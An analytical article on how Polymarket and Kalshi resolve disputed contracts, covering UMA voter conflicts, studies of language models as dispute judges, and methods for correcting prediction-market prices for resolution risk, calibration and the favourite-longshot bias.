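The 60% figure is the least damaging of these, since people who vote on prediction markets can be expected to trade on them too. The one-in-five figure is more relevant, and it is a minimum because a voter can trade from a wallet that nobody has connected to them. But it doesn't show how much money the voter had at stake or whether their tokens affected the result. The wallet counts also don't show how many people voted, since one person can own several wallets and one wallet can vote for many people. UMA.rocks, a startup whose users pool their tokens and let a committee vote for them, accounts for about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to the blog post *Strange Judges* (2026).

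The best-known case became that of a committee member called "Scout", whom UMA.rocks removed after allegations of market manipulation. Scout denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them. Scout told the Journal that the only alternative to judges who trade was "morons" with no stake in the result, who spend "five minutes max" on research.

Someone has to read the rule, the news reports and any earlier rulings before voting on a disputed contract, and a person with $50,000 on the outcome will do it. But that stake also gives them a reason to vote for their own side whatever they find. The obvious fix is to ban people from voting on contracts in which they hold a position, though this would be very hard to enforce against anonymous wallets.

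UMA relies mainly on the price of its token to prevent corruption. As Kota describes the design, buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain by controlling it. This protects against outsiders who hold no tokens, but someone who already has a large stake does not need to buy one. The penalty for voting with the losing side also makes large holders more powerful, because smaller voters who expect them to win have a reason to vote the same way. In principle, a few wallets could decide a close case without holding a majority.

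It is harder to establish whether this has happened. DL News found that prominent members of one trading chat had won thousands of dollars on disputed contracts and had rarely lost. One of them, who uses the name Kylasa, denied any wrongdoing. Such a record could come from manipulation or from skill at guessing how UMA holders will vote. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

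Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of contracts trigger a vote. That figure is more useful to someone who trades football results than to someone who follows politics, because the many routine contracts keep the percentage low, and it shows little about how often contested political questions go to a vote. According to Outlook Money, 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. By mid-May, traders had disputed more than 1,150 contracts that year, more than in all of 2025.

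Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and said improvements are coming. The company says it is working to make resolution more transparent and reliable. Little seems to have changed apart from the restrictions on proposers, which predate the Journal's report. Nischal Shetty, the founder of the crypto exchange WazirX, told Outlook Money that governance reforms were on hold.

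Polymarket could make the rulings itself, as it already does on its US exchange. Nic Carter, a crypto investor, thinks it should, and objects to leaving the job to "mysterious, anonymous token holders". According to Chepkova, outsourcing disputes to UMA in 2022 strengthened Polymarket's legal argument that its offshore venue was decentralised and outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. Taking the decisions back would weaken that argument, so Polymarket might not want to.

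### Kalshi's staff and the Super Bowl "performance"

Kalshi sends ambiguous cases to an internal body that Kota calls the Outcome Review Committee. Unlike a UMA wallet, Kalshi is a company that customers can identify and sue, as the traders in the Khamenei case have done. It also collects fees whichever side wins, so it has less reason than a trader to prefer one outcome. However, Kalshi is interpreting its own wording, and its affiliated trading team may hold positions in a contract when staff rule on it.

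The dispute over whether Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance" shows how much discretion the staff have. Polymarket paid out on Yes. Kalshi called the cameo ambiguous, according to a February 2026 headline listed on Fortune's *Polymarket* page, and used a rule that lets it pay both sides at the last price when it cannot determine an outcome.

Under such a clause, if Yes last traded at 30 cents, each Yes share pays 30 cents and each No share pays 70. That works as a refund only for people who bought near the last price. Someone who had paid 60 cents for Yes would lose half their money even though Kalshi never ruled that the answer was No. The death clause in the Khamenei contract pays out in a similar way, but it depends on a fact that traders can prepare for, while this clause applies when Kalshi's staff judge that the question has no clear answer.

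This affects what a price means. Suppose traders see a 30% chance of a clear Yes, a 50% chance of a clear No and a 20% chance of something in between. If Kalshi pays the last price in the unclear cases, and that price has been steady, the fair price P for Yes satisfies

P = 0.30 + 0.20 × P, which gives P = 37.5 cents.

That is the chance of Yes among the clear outcomes only (30 out of 80). On Polymarket, where voters would probably pick a side, the fair price could be from 30 to 50 cents, depending on how traders expect the vote to go. Prices on the two venues could differ by more than 10 cents even if everybody agreed on what was likely to happen on stage.

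### What US law requires

Kalshi and Polymarket's US exchange come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. The act allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under CFTC guidance, cash-settled contracts should use a settlement source that is reliable, public and timely, which is one reason Kalshi's bill contracts name the Library of Congress. An exchange must also publish its rules, give customers a way to pursue disputes and minimise conflicts of interest in its own decisions. The CFTC can block contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. That probably helps explain why Kalshi avoids paying out on a death.

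UMA voting would be hardest to reconcile with the duty to minimise conflicts of interest, because voters can rule on their own bets. But the act doesn't say who within an exchange must make a ruling, and the CFTC doesn't check each ruling before the exchange pays out. The CFTC may never have examined the contract's wording closely either, because exchanges certify their own contracts. Its new rules on event contracts, published in late 2026, add to these duties, which the agency cannot repeal because they come from an act of Congress.

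Federal law gives a trader on a US exchange a responsible company and a regulator to complain to, but it doesn't guarantee that the contract will define a term like "performance".

### AI models as judges

A language model might seem like a neutral alternative to token holders with conflicts of interest and staff with discretion. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts that had since resolved. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

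| Model | Rulings matched, of 259 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 185 | 71.43% |

The top three models are too close to rank, and stronger models have come out since. A larger problem is that the study used UMA's rulings as the answer key, so a model that correctly answered No on the minerals deal would be marked wrong. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show who was right in the 27 cases where DeepSeek and the voters differed. If UMA voters were wrong in 13 of the 259 cases, or 5%, DeepSeek's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the same mistakes it made.

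Agreement could also be high because the model and the voters had the same cues. A clarification from Polymarket, an earlier ruling or a price of 97 cents during the vote would make a model more likely to pick the outcome the voters were about to choose. Base rates may also explain some of the agreement. Wen and colleagues do not report how the rulings split between Yes and No. If three-quarters were No, a program that always answered No would agree with 75% of them, more than the weakest model did.

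They also tested whether models could predict from a contract's rules whether it would be disputed. On 1,098 contracts, half of them disputed, the best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It caught about a third of the disputed contracts and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the others. In practice, only about one proposal in a hundred is disputed, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the contracts the model flagged would be disputed. These results don't justify Wen and colleagues' conclusion that wording does not play a decisive role in causing disputes, because a model working from twelve examples may have missed what a better reader would see.

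Kota's study used 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi, most of them presumably routine. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same search results for each question, ten at most. The best single model matched Kalshi's ruling on 82.42% of questions. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched it on 83.43% of all questions and 79.4% of those about politics. Combining the models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

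All three models wrongly answered No when asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. Kalshi's answer was Yes. The models concluded from the search results that the cuts would probably pass the threshold, but no source confirmed that a bill had become law, and they treated this as evidence that none had.

Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and answer again, and this version scored only 76.11%. The discussion turned 45 of the 3,567 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two doesn't support Kota's explanation that the score was low because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models in this version must already have been doing worse before they saw each other's arguments, perhaps because of different prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether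 debate helps.

The more useful result is that the models' agreement and confidence indicate when to trust them. When all three agreed with high average confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they matched Kalshi 97.87% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority matched it only 57.82% of the time. Kota proposes sending the uncertain cases to human arbitrators, which would leave the hardest political questions with the token holders or staff who decide them now.

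## Estimating how far the ruling may depart from the event

Traders set a price before they know the event's outcome or the ruling on it, so the price combines forecasts of both. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that a casual reader cannot see the two forecasts in the price. Anyone willing to make two rough guesses about the ruling can separate them.

### Two ways to a Yes

Start from the event the reader cares about, which may not be the one in the rule. A contract can resolve Yes because that event happened and counted, or because something else counted although the event did not happen. Leaving aside fees and traders' biases, the fair price is

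price = P(event) × P(Yes given event) + P(no event) × P(Yes given no event)

Suppose the event has a 10% chance. If it happens, there is an 80% chance of a Yes ruling, and if it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance of one. Then

price = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 12.5 cents

Of those 12.5 cents, 4.5 (36%) come from cases where the event did not happen. Both kinds of error have occurred on Polymarket. The Ukrainian minerals contract paid Yes without a confirmed deal, and the Strategy contract paid No even though the company had sold bitcoin in time.

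The resolution risk in this example, meaning the chance that the ruling differs from what happened, is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 6.5%. The price is only 2.5 points too high, because one type of error raises it and the other lowers it.

The formula also covers contracts that can pay between $0 and $1, with P(Yes given event) replaced by the average payout if the event happens. For Kalshi's April contract on Khamenei, that average had to include the chance that he would die and the contract would pay 29 cents.

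The reader has to decide what counts as the event before using the formula. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an ambiguous contract may have no single correct outcome, and gives the Zelenskyy suit contract as an example. For that contract, the reader would first have to choose a definition of a suit.

### Working back from the price

Write a for P(Yes given event) and b for P(Yes given no event). Rearranging the formula gives

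P(event) = (price − b) / (a − b)

With a price of 12.5 cents, a = 80% and b = 5%, this is 0.075 / 0.75, which gives the original 10%. The next table keeps the same price and changes the guesses about the ruling.

| | b = 0% | b = 5% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 95% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| a = 80% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| a = 60% | 20.8% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

The same price is compatible with a 3% chance and a 21% chance of the event. Most of the difference comes from b. Starting from the middle cell, adding one point to b lowers the estimate by 1.2 points, while adding one point to a lowers it by only 0.13. Changing b has a larger effect because b applies to the 90% of cases in which the event doesn't happen, whereas a applies to the other 10%.

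For the same reason, the distortion is proportionally worst for unlikely events. With a at 80% and b at 5%, an event with a 1% chance has a fair price of 5.75 cents, nearly six times its probability. At a 20% chance, the errors cancel and the price matches the probability. At 90%, the price is 72.5 cents, a larger gap in cents but a much smaller one in proportion. That price also implies a 27.5% chance that the event won't happen, nearly three times the true 10%. Most bills never become law, so contracts on legislation tend to cover unlikely events, where a reader may be trying to tell a 1% risk from a 6% one.

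The price also sets an upper limit on the traders' estimate of b. If Yes trades at 3 cents, they can't collectively believe that b is 5%, because false Yes rulings alone would then make the share worth more than 3 cents. A reader who thinks b is 5% disagrees with the traders about the rule, and should reread it before concluding that they are wrong.

Once the facts are public, as they were in the Strategy dispute, the price reflects only what traders expect the ruling to be, and they can be badly wrong. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, recounts that the price of Yes on US forces "entering Iran" fell to near zero because traders thought the rescue didn't count, but the voters then ruled that it did. Nechepurenko knows of no diagnostic that separates uncertainty about how a rule will be applied from informed trading on the event itself, so an outsider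 has to estimate a and b from the text of the rule and the record of past disputes.

### How often traders challenge an outcome

Three datasets give different dispute rates for Polymarket. Nechepurenko's blockchain records stop in November 2025. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) counts disputed contracts among those listed between January 2023 and May 2026. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, from October 2020 to the end of August 2026.

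| Dataset | Disputes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | 1,634 disputed contracts | 529,408 contracts | 0.31% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.20% |

The dispute rates probably differ mainly because Polymarket's contracts have changed. Even within Nechepurenko's data, the rate ranges from 0.26% to 2.6% depending on the software version. If Jia and colleagues' count includes everything in Nechepurenko's, the nine months after November 2025 added about 2,700 disputes on nearly two million proposals, a rate of 0.14%. By then, Polymarket was listing far more short-lived, repetitive contracts. Of the contracts Mahrous and Di Pietro could check for disputes, 40% resolve from an official sports result, and traders disputed only 0.15% of those.

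None of these figures can stand in for a or b, partly because many disputes are only about timing. Liu and colleagues sorted 3,323 challenged cases from UMA's voting records before June 2026. In 53.9% of them the ruling was "too early". Another 24.8% ended in Yes, 19.3% in No and 2.1% in "unknown". (The total is so much higher than Nechepurenko's 253 repeat challenges that it probably includes votes on first challenges, which do not decide the payout.)

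Dispute counts also omit cases where the rule clearly covers something other than the event in the title. A contract with a rule as narrow as Kalshi's on AI laws could resolve No without dispute and still mislead someone who read only the title.

The average rate understates the risk for the contracts people quote. Disputed contracts account for 5.8% of trading volume in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample, and 8.6% of volume among contracts whose dispute history is visible. The second figure implies that the average disputed contract had about 30 times the volume of the average undisputed one. The dispute itself generates some of that volume, as in the Zelenskyy contract, but a large contract also gives the losing side more reason to post a $750 bond.

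### What disputed contracts have in common

Mahrous and Di Pietro have made the most thorough attempt so far to link disputes to how a contract is written. They collected 802,863 resolved Polymarket contracts and recorded only what a trader could see at listing: the topic, the wording, the named source and the design of the rule. Dispute histories exist for 529,408 of them, and most of the rest are older. They counted a contract as disputed if anyone had challenged a proposed outcome.

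Raw dispute rates vary widely with the source of evidence. The rate is 0.08% for contracts that resolve from a price feed on the blockchain, 0.66% where the contract's description is the only guide, and 1.01% where the researchers' software could not identify a source. It is 1.64% for contracts on whether a public figure or news outlet mentions a keyword. Contracts that rely on entertainment references, such as box-office trackers, have the highest rate, 3.79%, but this is based on 18 disputes among 475 contracts.

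Contracts on different topics differ in both their wording and how often they are disputed. To separate the effect of wording from that of topic, Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each of the 1,634 disputed contracts with up to four undisputed ones, 6,520 in all, on the same topic (such as tennis), from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Because matched contracts share a source type, they estimated the effect of source type separately, with models that adjust for topic and quarter.

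The results are odds ratios. The odds of a dispute are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds for one kind of contract by the odds for another. Disputes are so rare here that the odds almost equal the chance, so an odds ratio of 2 means roughly double the chance of a dispute.

| Feature of the contract | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
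| Rules one school grade harder to read | Rules one grade easier | 1.23 |
| No identifiable source | An automatic data feed | 4.93 |
| A freely accessible public source | No identifiable source | 0.56 |
| A paywalled or restricted source | No identifiable source | 0.18 |
| At least one edge-case clause | No such clause | 3.8 |
| Fuller edge-case coverage | Thinner coverage, among contracts with a clause | 0.25 |

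Reading difficulty is the steadiest of these results. The measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which rises with longer sentences and words, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio per grade is 1.14 to 1.34. If the effect compounds, rules three grades harder to read have nearly twice the odds of a dispute. The absolute risk would still be small, rising from 0.31% to about 0.6%.

The result for sources is easy to understand, since a data feed reports a number and a news story needs interpretation. The low figure for paywalled sources is harder to explain. Contracts that cite them may tend to concern specialist data with little room for argument. The figure also has a wide interval (0.07 to 0.44), and it does not show that putting evidence behind a paywall prevents disputes.

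An edge-case clause says what happens if, for instance, a match is postponed or a source is unavailable. Contracts with at least one such clause have nearly four times the odds of a dispute, but among those contracts, fuller coverage of edge cases goes with lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro attribute the higher odds to "anticipated ambiguity", meaning that people add a clause when they expect trouble. On this account, the clauses don't cause the disputes, and covering more edge cases in a risky contract may well help prevent them. If a contract covers only one edge case, someone reading its price has reason to look for cases the writer left out.

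### How far to trust these findings

The features help rank contracts by risk of dispute. Mahrous and Di Pietro's model has an AUC of 0.78, which means that it gives a randomly chosen disputed contract a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model is poor at identifying individual disputes. Among the 5% of contracts with the highest scores, traders disputed only about 1.7%. That is more than five times the average rate, but nearly three-quarters of all disputes were over contracts outside this group.

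The odds ratios are associations, as Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge. Their analysis of trading volume shows how misleading an apparent wording effect can be. When they compared contracts within the same event, vague language seemed to multiply volume by more than 500. But the vague phrases were standard text that appeared almost only in the largest contract of each event. When they compared only contracts with the same structure, the effect nearly vanished.

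Trading volume may also distort the dispute results. The study found that contracts with harder rules and more edge-case clauses tend to attract more trading, but it did not match disputed and undisputed contracts on volume. Some of the extra disputes may therefore come from the money at stake rather than from confusing text.

The sample also contains little about policy. Politics and media together make up 2.5% of it, or about 20,000 contracts. A single template, on whether Trump or political media will mention certain words, accounts for 10,998 contracts, so it probably makes up more than half of that group. Traders disputed 1.00% of those contracts. The study measured edge-case coverage by searching for phrases about postponements, cancellations, ties and unavailable sources, which suit a football match better than a policy edge case such as a bill becoming law without a signature.

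Wen and colleagues got weaker results when they asked language models to predict disputes from a contract's rules, but this is compatible with an AUC of 0.78. The language models were given only a few examples and had to answer yes or no, while Mahrous and Di Pietro's model learned from more than a thousand disputes and only had to rank contracts by risk of dispute. It could also learn how often each topic and type of source had led to disputes, which no one can tell from reading a single rule.

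As a rough comparison, the best language model's hit and false-alarm rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.62 if the risk scores of disputed and undisputed contracts followed bell curves of equal width. So the language model did worse than the other method but better than chance, and neither method can identify in advance which contracts traders will dispute.

### Putting a range on one contract

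A dispute rate averages over many contracts in which nothing close to the line ever happened. For a single contract, it is better to think about the near misses, meaning events that fall short of the one the reader cares about but might still produce a Yes:

b = P(near miss given no event) × P(Yes given near miss)

The following procedure needs only the rule and a calculator.

1. Write down the event that matters to the decision in one sentence, without looking at the contract's title.
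2. Read the full rule and list the near misses. Give each a low and a high probability, multiply by the chance that it would count, and add the results to get a range for b.
3. List the ways the event could happen and still lead to a No, such as late evidence or an exception in the rule. Subtract their total probability from 100% to get a range for a.
4. Allow for mistaken rulings. For a rule with a clear official source, up to 1% in each direction seems enough. Allow more if the rule has no source, is hard to read, or covers only one of several obvious edge cases.
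5. Calculate P(event) twice. The highest values of a and b give the lowest estimate, and the lowest values give the highest. Treat a negative answer as a sign that the guess for b is too high for the price.
6. If another venue has a similar contract, compare the rules before the prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found that even equivalent contracts differ in price by 2–4% on average, so a gap of that size is no evidence of a difference in resolution risk. A larger gap may be. They cite two contracts on New York's highest temperature, one of which uses a weather station in Central Park and the other one at LaGuardia Airport.

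For very large Polymarket contracts, the estimate should also give some weight to the possibility of a corrupt vote. Liu and colleagues compared the open interest in about 3,000 challenged contracts with the value of the UMA tokens staked at the time. In 24 of them, the open interest exceeded the value of the stake needed to control the vote. Open interest overstates what an attacker could earn, since nobody is likely to own all of one side, but the cost of buying votes gave those contracts little protection.

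Resolution risk hardly matters for the Clarity Act contract if the reader wants to know whether the bill will become law in 2026 by any route. Almost nothing short of the bill becoming law would count as Yes, so b might be 0–1%. The main risk in the other direction is that the bill becomes law without a signature and the contract resolves No, so a might be 95–99%. At the late-August price of 21 cents, the two calculations give probabilities of 20% and 22%.

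Suppose a contract asks whether the United States and China will "reach an agreement on AI" by June 30, and Yes trades at 12 cents. The reader cares about a binding agreement, but the rule doesn't specify which kind counts. Without a binding agreement, there might still be a 10–20% chance that the two governments issue a joint statement, and UMA voters might count it as an agreement half the time, which puts b at 5–10%. A binding agreement would very probably count, so a is 90–99%. The lower estimate is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.99 − 0.10), or about 2%, and the higher is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. A newspaper that reported a 12% chance of a binding agreement would be overstating it even if the higher estimate is right.

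## Turning a price into a probability

Even when a contract's rule is perfectly clear, its price can differ noticeably from the true chance of a Yes ruling. The usual test is calibration, which compares prices with how often contracts at those prices resolve Yes. If 83% of the contracts trading at 70 cents resolve Yes, a reader who sees a price of 70 cents should estimate the chance at 83%.

In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) ran this test on 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Prices of political contracts on Kalshi differed from the actual frequencies by 11.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for entertainment, the next-worst category, and 0.8 for sports. Political prices tend to be too close to 50 cents, so contracts on likely events are underpriced and those on unlikely events are overpriced.

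### The recalibration formula

Le summarises the error with a formula called logistic recalibration:

logit(P) = a + b × logit(price)

P is the corrected chance of a Yes ruling, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The calibration slope b moves the estimate away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. The intercept a raises or lowers the chance of Yes at every price. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price needs no correction.

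The same calculation works without logarithms if you convert the price to odds, raise the odds to the power b, multiply by e^a, and convert the result back to a probability.

For political contracts on Kalshi, Le found a slope of 1.83 between two days and a month before the close, and 1.73 more than a month before. With the intercept set to zero, this gives:

- **70 cents, a week out.** The odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Raised to the power 1.83, they become 4.71, and 4.71 / 5.71 is about 83%.
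- **17 cents, several months out.** The odds are 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205. Raised to the power 1.73, they become 0.064, and 0.064 / 1.064 is about 6%.

The intercept for politics is close to zero on average, but it varies between groups of trades. Le estimated it for 36 groups, divided by trade size and time to close. It was typically 0.21 away from zero, and at most 0.50.

| Intercept | 70 cents, a week out | 17 cents, months out |
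|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 74% | 4% |
| −0.21 | 79% | 5% |
| 0 | 83% | 6% |
| +0.21 | 85% | 7% |
| +0.50 | 89% | 10% |

The corrected figure is still the chance of a Yes ruling, so any adjustment for resolution risk comes after this step.

### Whether the slopes apply to legislation

Le found the same general pattern on Polymarket, where the average political slope was 1.45, compared with 1.61 on Kalshi. But the two venues differ most at long horizons, where most contracts on bills trade.

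| Time to close | Kalshi slope | 17 cents becomes | Polymarket slope | 17 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days | 1.52 | 8% | 1.20 | 13% |
| 2 days to a week | 1.83 | 5% | 2.08 | 4% |
| A week to a month | 1.83 | 5% | 1.67 | 7% |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 6% | 1.08 | 15% |

So the correction from 17% to 6% applies only to Kalshi. On Polymarket, political prices more than a month out needed almost no correction. For the Clarity Act contract, priced at 21 cents in late August, the Polymarket slope gives a probability of 19% and the Kalshi slope gives 9%.

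The slope of 1.83 is also sensitive to which contracts are included. Different contracts trade at different horizons, so Le repeated the analysis on Kalshi contracts that had traded in each of four broad periods. In that sample, the political slope was 1.24 between a day and a week before the close, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of 74% instead of 83%. More than a month before the close, the slope was 1.63, close to the original figure.

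Elections dominate political trading, and they are a bigger problem for anyone interested in bills because one election night settles many contracts together. Donald Trump won all seven swing states in 2024, so every contract that made him a modest favourite in one of them looks underpriced in hindsight. Those contracts push the slope up, but their outcomes were linked, so they are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

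Kalshi's Electoral College contracts had slopes between 1.53 and 2.87, depending on the horizon. Contracts on the Trump administration, probably the closest in Le's results to policy contracts, had slopes between 0.54 and 1.64. A slope of 0.54 turns a price of 17 cents into a probability of 30%, while a slope of 1.64 turns it into 7%, so for some policy contracts the correction may move the estimate in the wrong direction.

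Bills also differ from elections in how often the answer is Yes, since most bills never become law, while about 40% of the Kalshi political contracts in the sample resolved Yes. Large trades on Kalshi went through at more distorted prices than small ones (a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, against 1.19 for single-contract trades), so a contract on an obscure bill, with mostly small trades, might need less correction.

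A correction that fits past prices may not improve later ones. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, fitted a more flexible version of the formula to temperature contracts from December to May and tested it on July contracts. The scores barely changed, and the small improvement could have been chance. This result may not apply to political markets, whose prices have different faults, but Le also says it is unknown whether the slopes stay the same over time.

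These numbers are best used as a range. A political price of 70 cents a week out probably means a probability of 74% to 83%, and 17 cents several months out means about 6% to 15%. For a bill, the range should also include the unadjusted price.

### The favourite-longshot bias

Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and a slope above 1 is one measure of it. Another is how much money people would have made by buying at each price and holding until the contract resolved. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculates this for Polymarket using 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. It counts purchases of Yes or No shares below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favourites.

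| Purchases | Return on longshots | Return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, every contract weighted equally | −16.3% | +1.0% |
| Politics, every dollar weighted equally | −46.2% | +1.4% |
| All topics, every contract weighted equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| All topics, every dollar weighted equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| All topics, every event weighted equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |
| Sports, every contract weighted equally | +2.4% | −0.2% |

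Across all topics, returns on longshots depend on how the contracts are weighted. Longshots made money when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, into events and counted each event once. In politics, both weightings they report show clear losses on longshots and gains on favourites.

If the loss were the same at every price below 10 cents, a political share bought for 5 cents would have been worth between 2.7 and 4.2 cents. Le's long-horizon slopes convert a 5-cent price to a probability of 4% on Polymarket and less than 1% on Kalshi. The returns on Polymarket fit the milder correction, to 4%, better, although they include purchases made at all horizons.

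It is less clear why the bias exists. With every contract weighted equally, the largest errors on Polymarket were in the middle of the price range. Shares bought at around 35 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than their price implied, and those bought at just over 60 cents paid out about 7 points more often. Below 10 cents the errors were at most half a point, which is still a large percentage loss on a share costing a cent or two. A common explanation, that people overestimate small probabilities, wouldn't account for the errors at 35 cents or for why sports contracts show no such bias.

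Another explanation is that some people enjoy longshots as others enjoy lottery tickets. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the 10% of accounts that had most favored longshots in the past. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on those purchases, while everyone else lost 20.3% on theirs. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe take the similar losses as evidence against this explanation. That conclusion seems too strong, because if enthusiasts push up a price, everyone who buys at that price loses at the same rate.

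Accounts at every level of experience lost money on longshots, from 38% for the least experienced to 22% for the most experienced. Longshots also lost money in contracts without a reported fee, so neither inexperience nor fees fully explain the losses. Sellers may know more than buyers, but this can't be determined from the data. Or the price of an unlikely outcome may reflect the beliefs of the few people most eager to buy it rather than those of traders in general.

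### Why a price need not be the average belief

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that a price does not reveal traders' average belief when they differ in their beliefs or in their attitude to risk. Le cites this result, as do Qiu and Qiu.

Suppose all traders have the same budget, and each spends all of it on whichever side looks cheap. If a share s of the money goes to Yes at price p, it buys s / p Yes shares, and the rest buys (1 − s) / (1 − p) No shares. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so the two amounts must be equal, and that happens only when p = s. The price is therefore the share of the money that is on Yes. Two very different crowds can produce the same price:

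| | 30% of traders believe | 70% of traders believe | Average belief | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd A | 35% | 2% | 12% | 30 cents |
| Crowd B | 95% | 25% | 46% | 30 cents |

In crowd A, most people think the event is almost impossible, but the price comes from a minority who think it is somewhat likely. The headline "Traders see a 30% chance" would be wrong about both crowds.

The gap between the price and traders' average belief depends on how they size their bets. If traders follow the Kelly rule, staking more when they see a bigger advantage, the price equals their average belief weighted by wealth. Real traders presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and an outsider can't tell where. Checking calibration avoids this problem because it compares prices with outcomes and needs no assumption about what anyone believed.

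### Money tied up until the deadline

Very low prices on distant events can also overstate the probability, because traders may earn more elsewhere than by correcting them. Suppose a bill has a 1% chance of becoming law within a year, but Yes trades at 3 cents. A trader who spots the error can buy No at 97 cents, with an expected payout of 99 cents. The expected gain is 2 cents, or 2.1% over the year. If a government bond pays 4%, the same 97 cents would earn nearly 4 cents with no risk, so the trader has no reason to correct the price.

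At that interest rate, the trader would pay at most 0.99 / 1.04 = 95.2 cents for No, which corresponds to a Yes price of 4.8 cents. A buyer of Yes also has to wait for the money, and would pay at most 0.01 / 1.04, or just under 1 cent. Between those two prices, someone who knew the true chance would gain nothing by buying either Yes or No, so the price can stay at 3 cents indefinitely.

The longer the wait, the higher the price at which correcting it becomes worthwhile:

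| Time to the deadline | Lowest Yes price worth betting against, if the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 cents |
| 6 months | 2.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents |
| 2 years | 8.5 cents |

Even an impossible event could trade at 3.8 cents with a year to go. A 3-cent price on a distant policy outcome could therefore reflect almost any probability from zero to 3%, and a rise from 2 to 4 cents may not reflect any change in probability. The logistic formula doesn't help at these prices, because Le fitted it only to trades between 5 and 95 cents.

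A venue can reduce this cost by paying interest on open positions. If it paid 3.5% in the one-year example, the lowest price worth betting against would fall from 4.8 cents to about 1.5. Kalshi and Polymarket have both paid interest on some positions, but the rates and eligible contracts change, so it is worth checking a contract's current terms.

The evidence that tied-up money causes much of the longshot bias is weak. In some groups of Polymarket contracts, such as those on the candidates in one election, traders need less cash to bet against several outcomes at once. If tied-up money were the main cause, longshots in those groups should be less overpriced. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found slightly larger losses there (7.8%, against 5.9% elsewhere, weighting every contract equally). But the groups covered different events from the other contracts, and those differences could have offset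 the effect.

For prices above 5 cents, subtracting the cost of waiting and then applying a long-horizon slope can correct for the wait twice. Le estimated the slopes from actual prices, which already include any effect of the wait.

### Whether an event happens, and when

The price of a contract with a deadline depends on whether traders expect the event to happen and when. A low price may mean that they think a bill will never pass, or that they expect it to pass after the deadline. If the venue lists contracts on the same bill with different deadlines, their prices help to distinguish these two cases.

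In an October study, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, use the contracts on a US strike on Iran as an example. The strike came on February 28, 2026. A week earlier, Yes on a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents, by March 31 at 63 cents, and by December 31 at 75 cents. Taken at face value, these prices gave:

- a 20% chance of a strike by the end of February
- a 43% chance of one in March (63 − 20)
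- a 12% chance of one between April and December (75 − 63)
- a 25% chance of no strike in 2026.

The prices implied a 27% chance (0.20 / 0.75) that a strike would come by February 28, given that one happened that year. Someone who saw only the 20-cent contract would have thought a strike unlikely, when traders thought it likely but expected it later. Applying Le's Kalshi slope a week before the strike would have lowered the 20% estimate to 7%. One case can't show that the correction is wrong, but the slope was estimated from elections, which are very different from wars.

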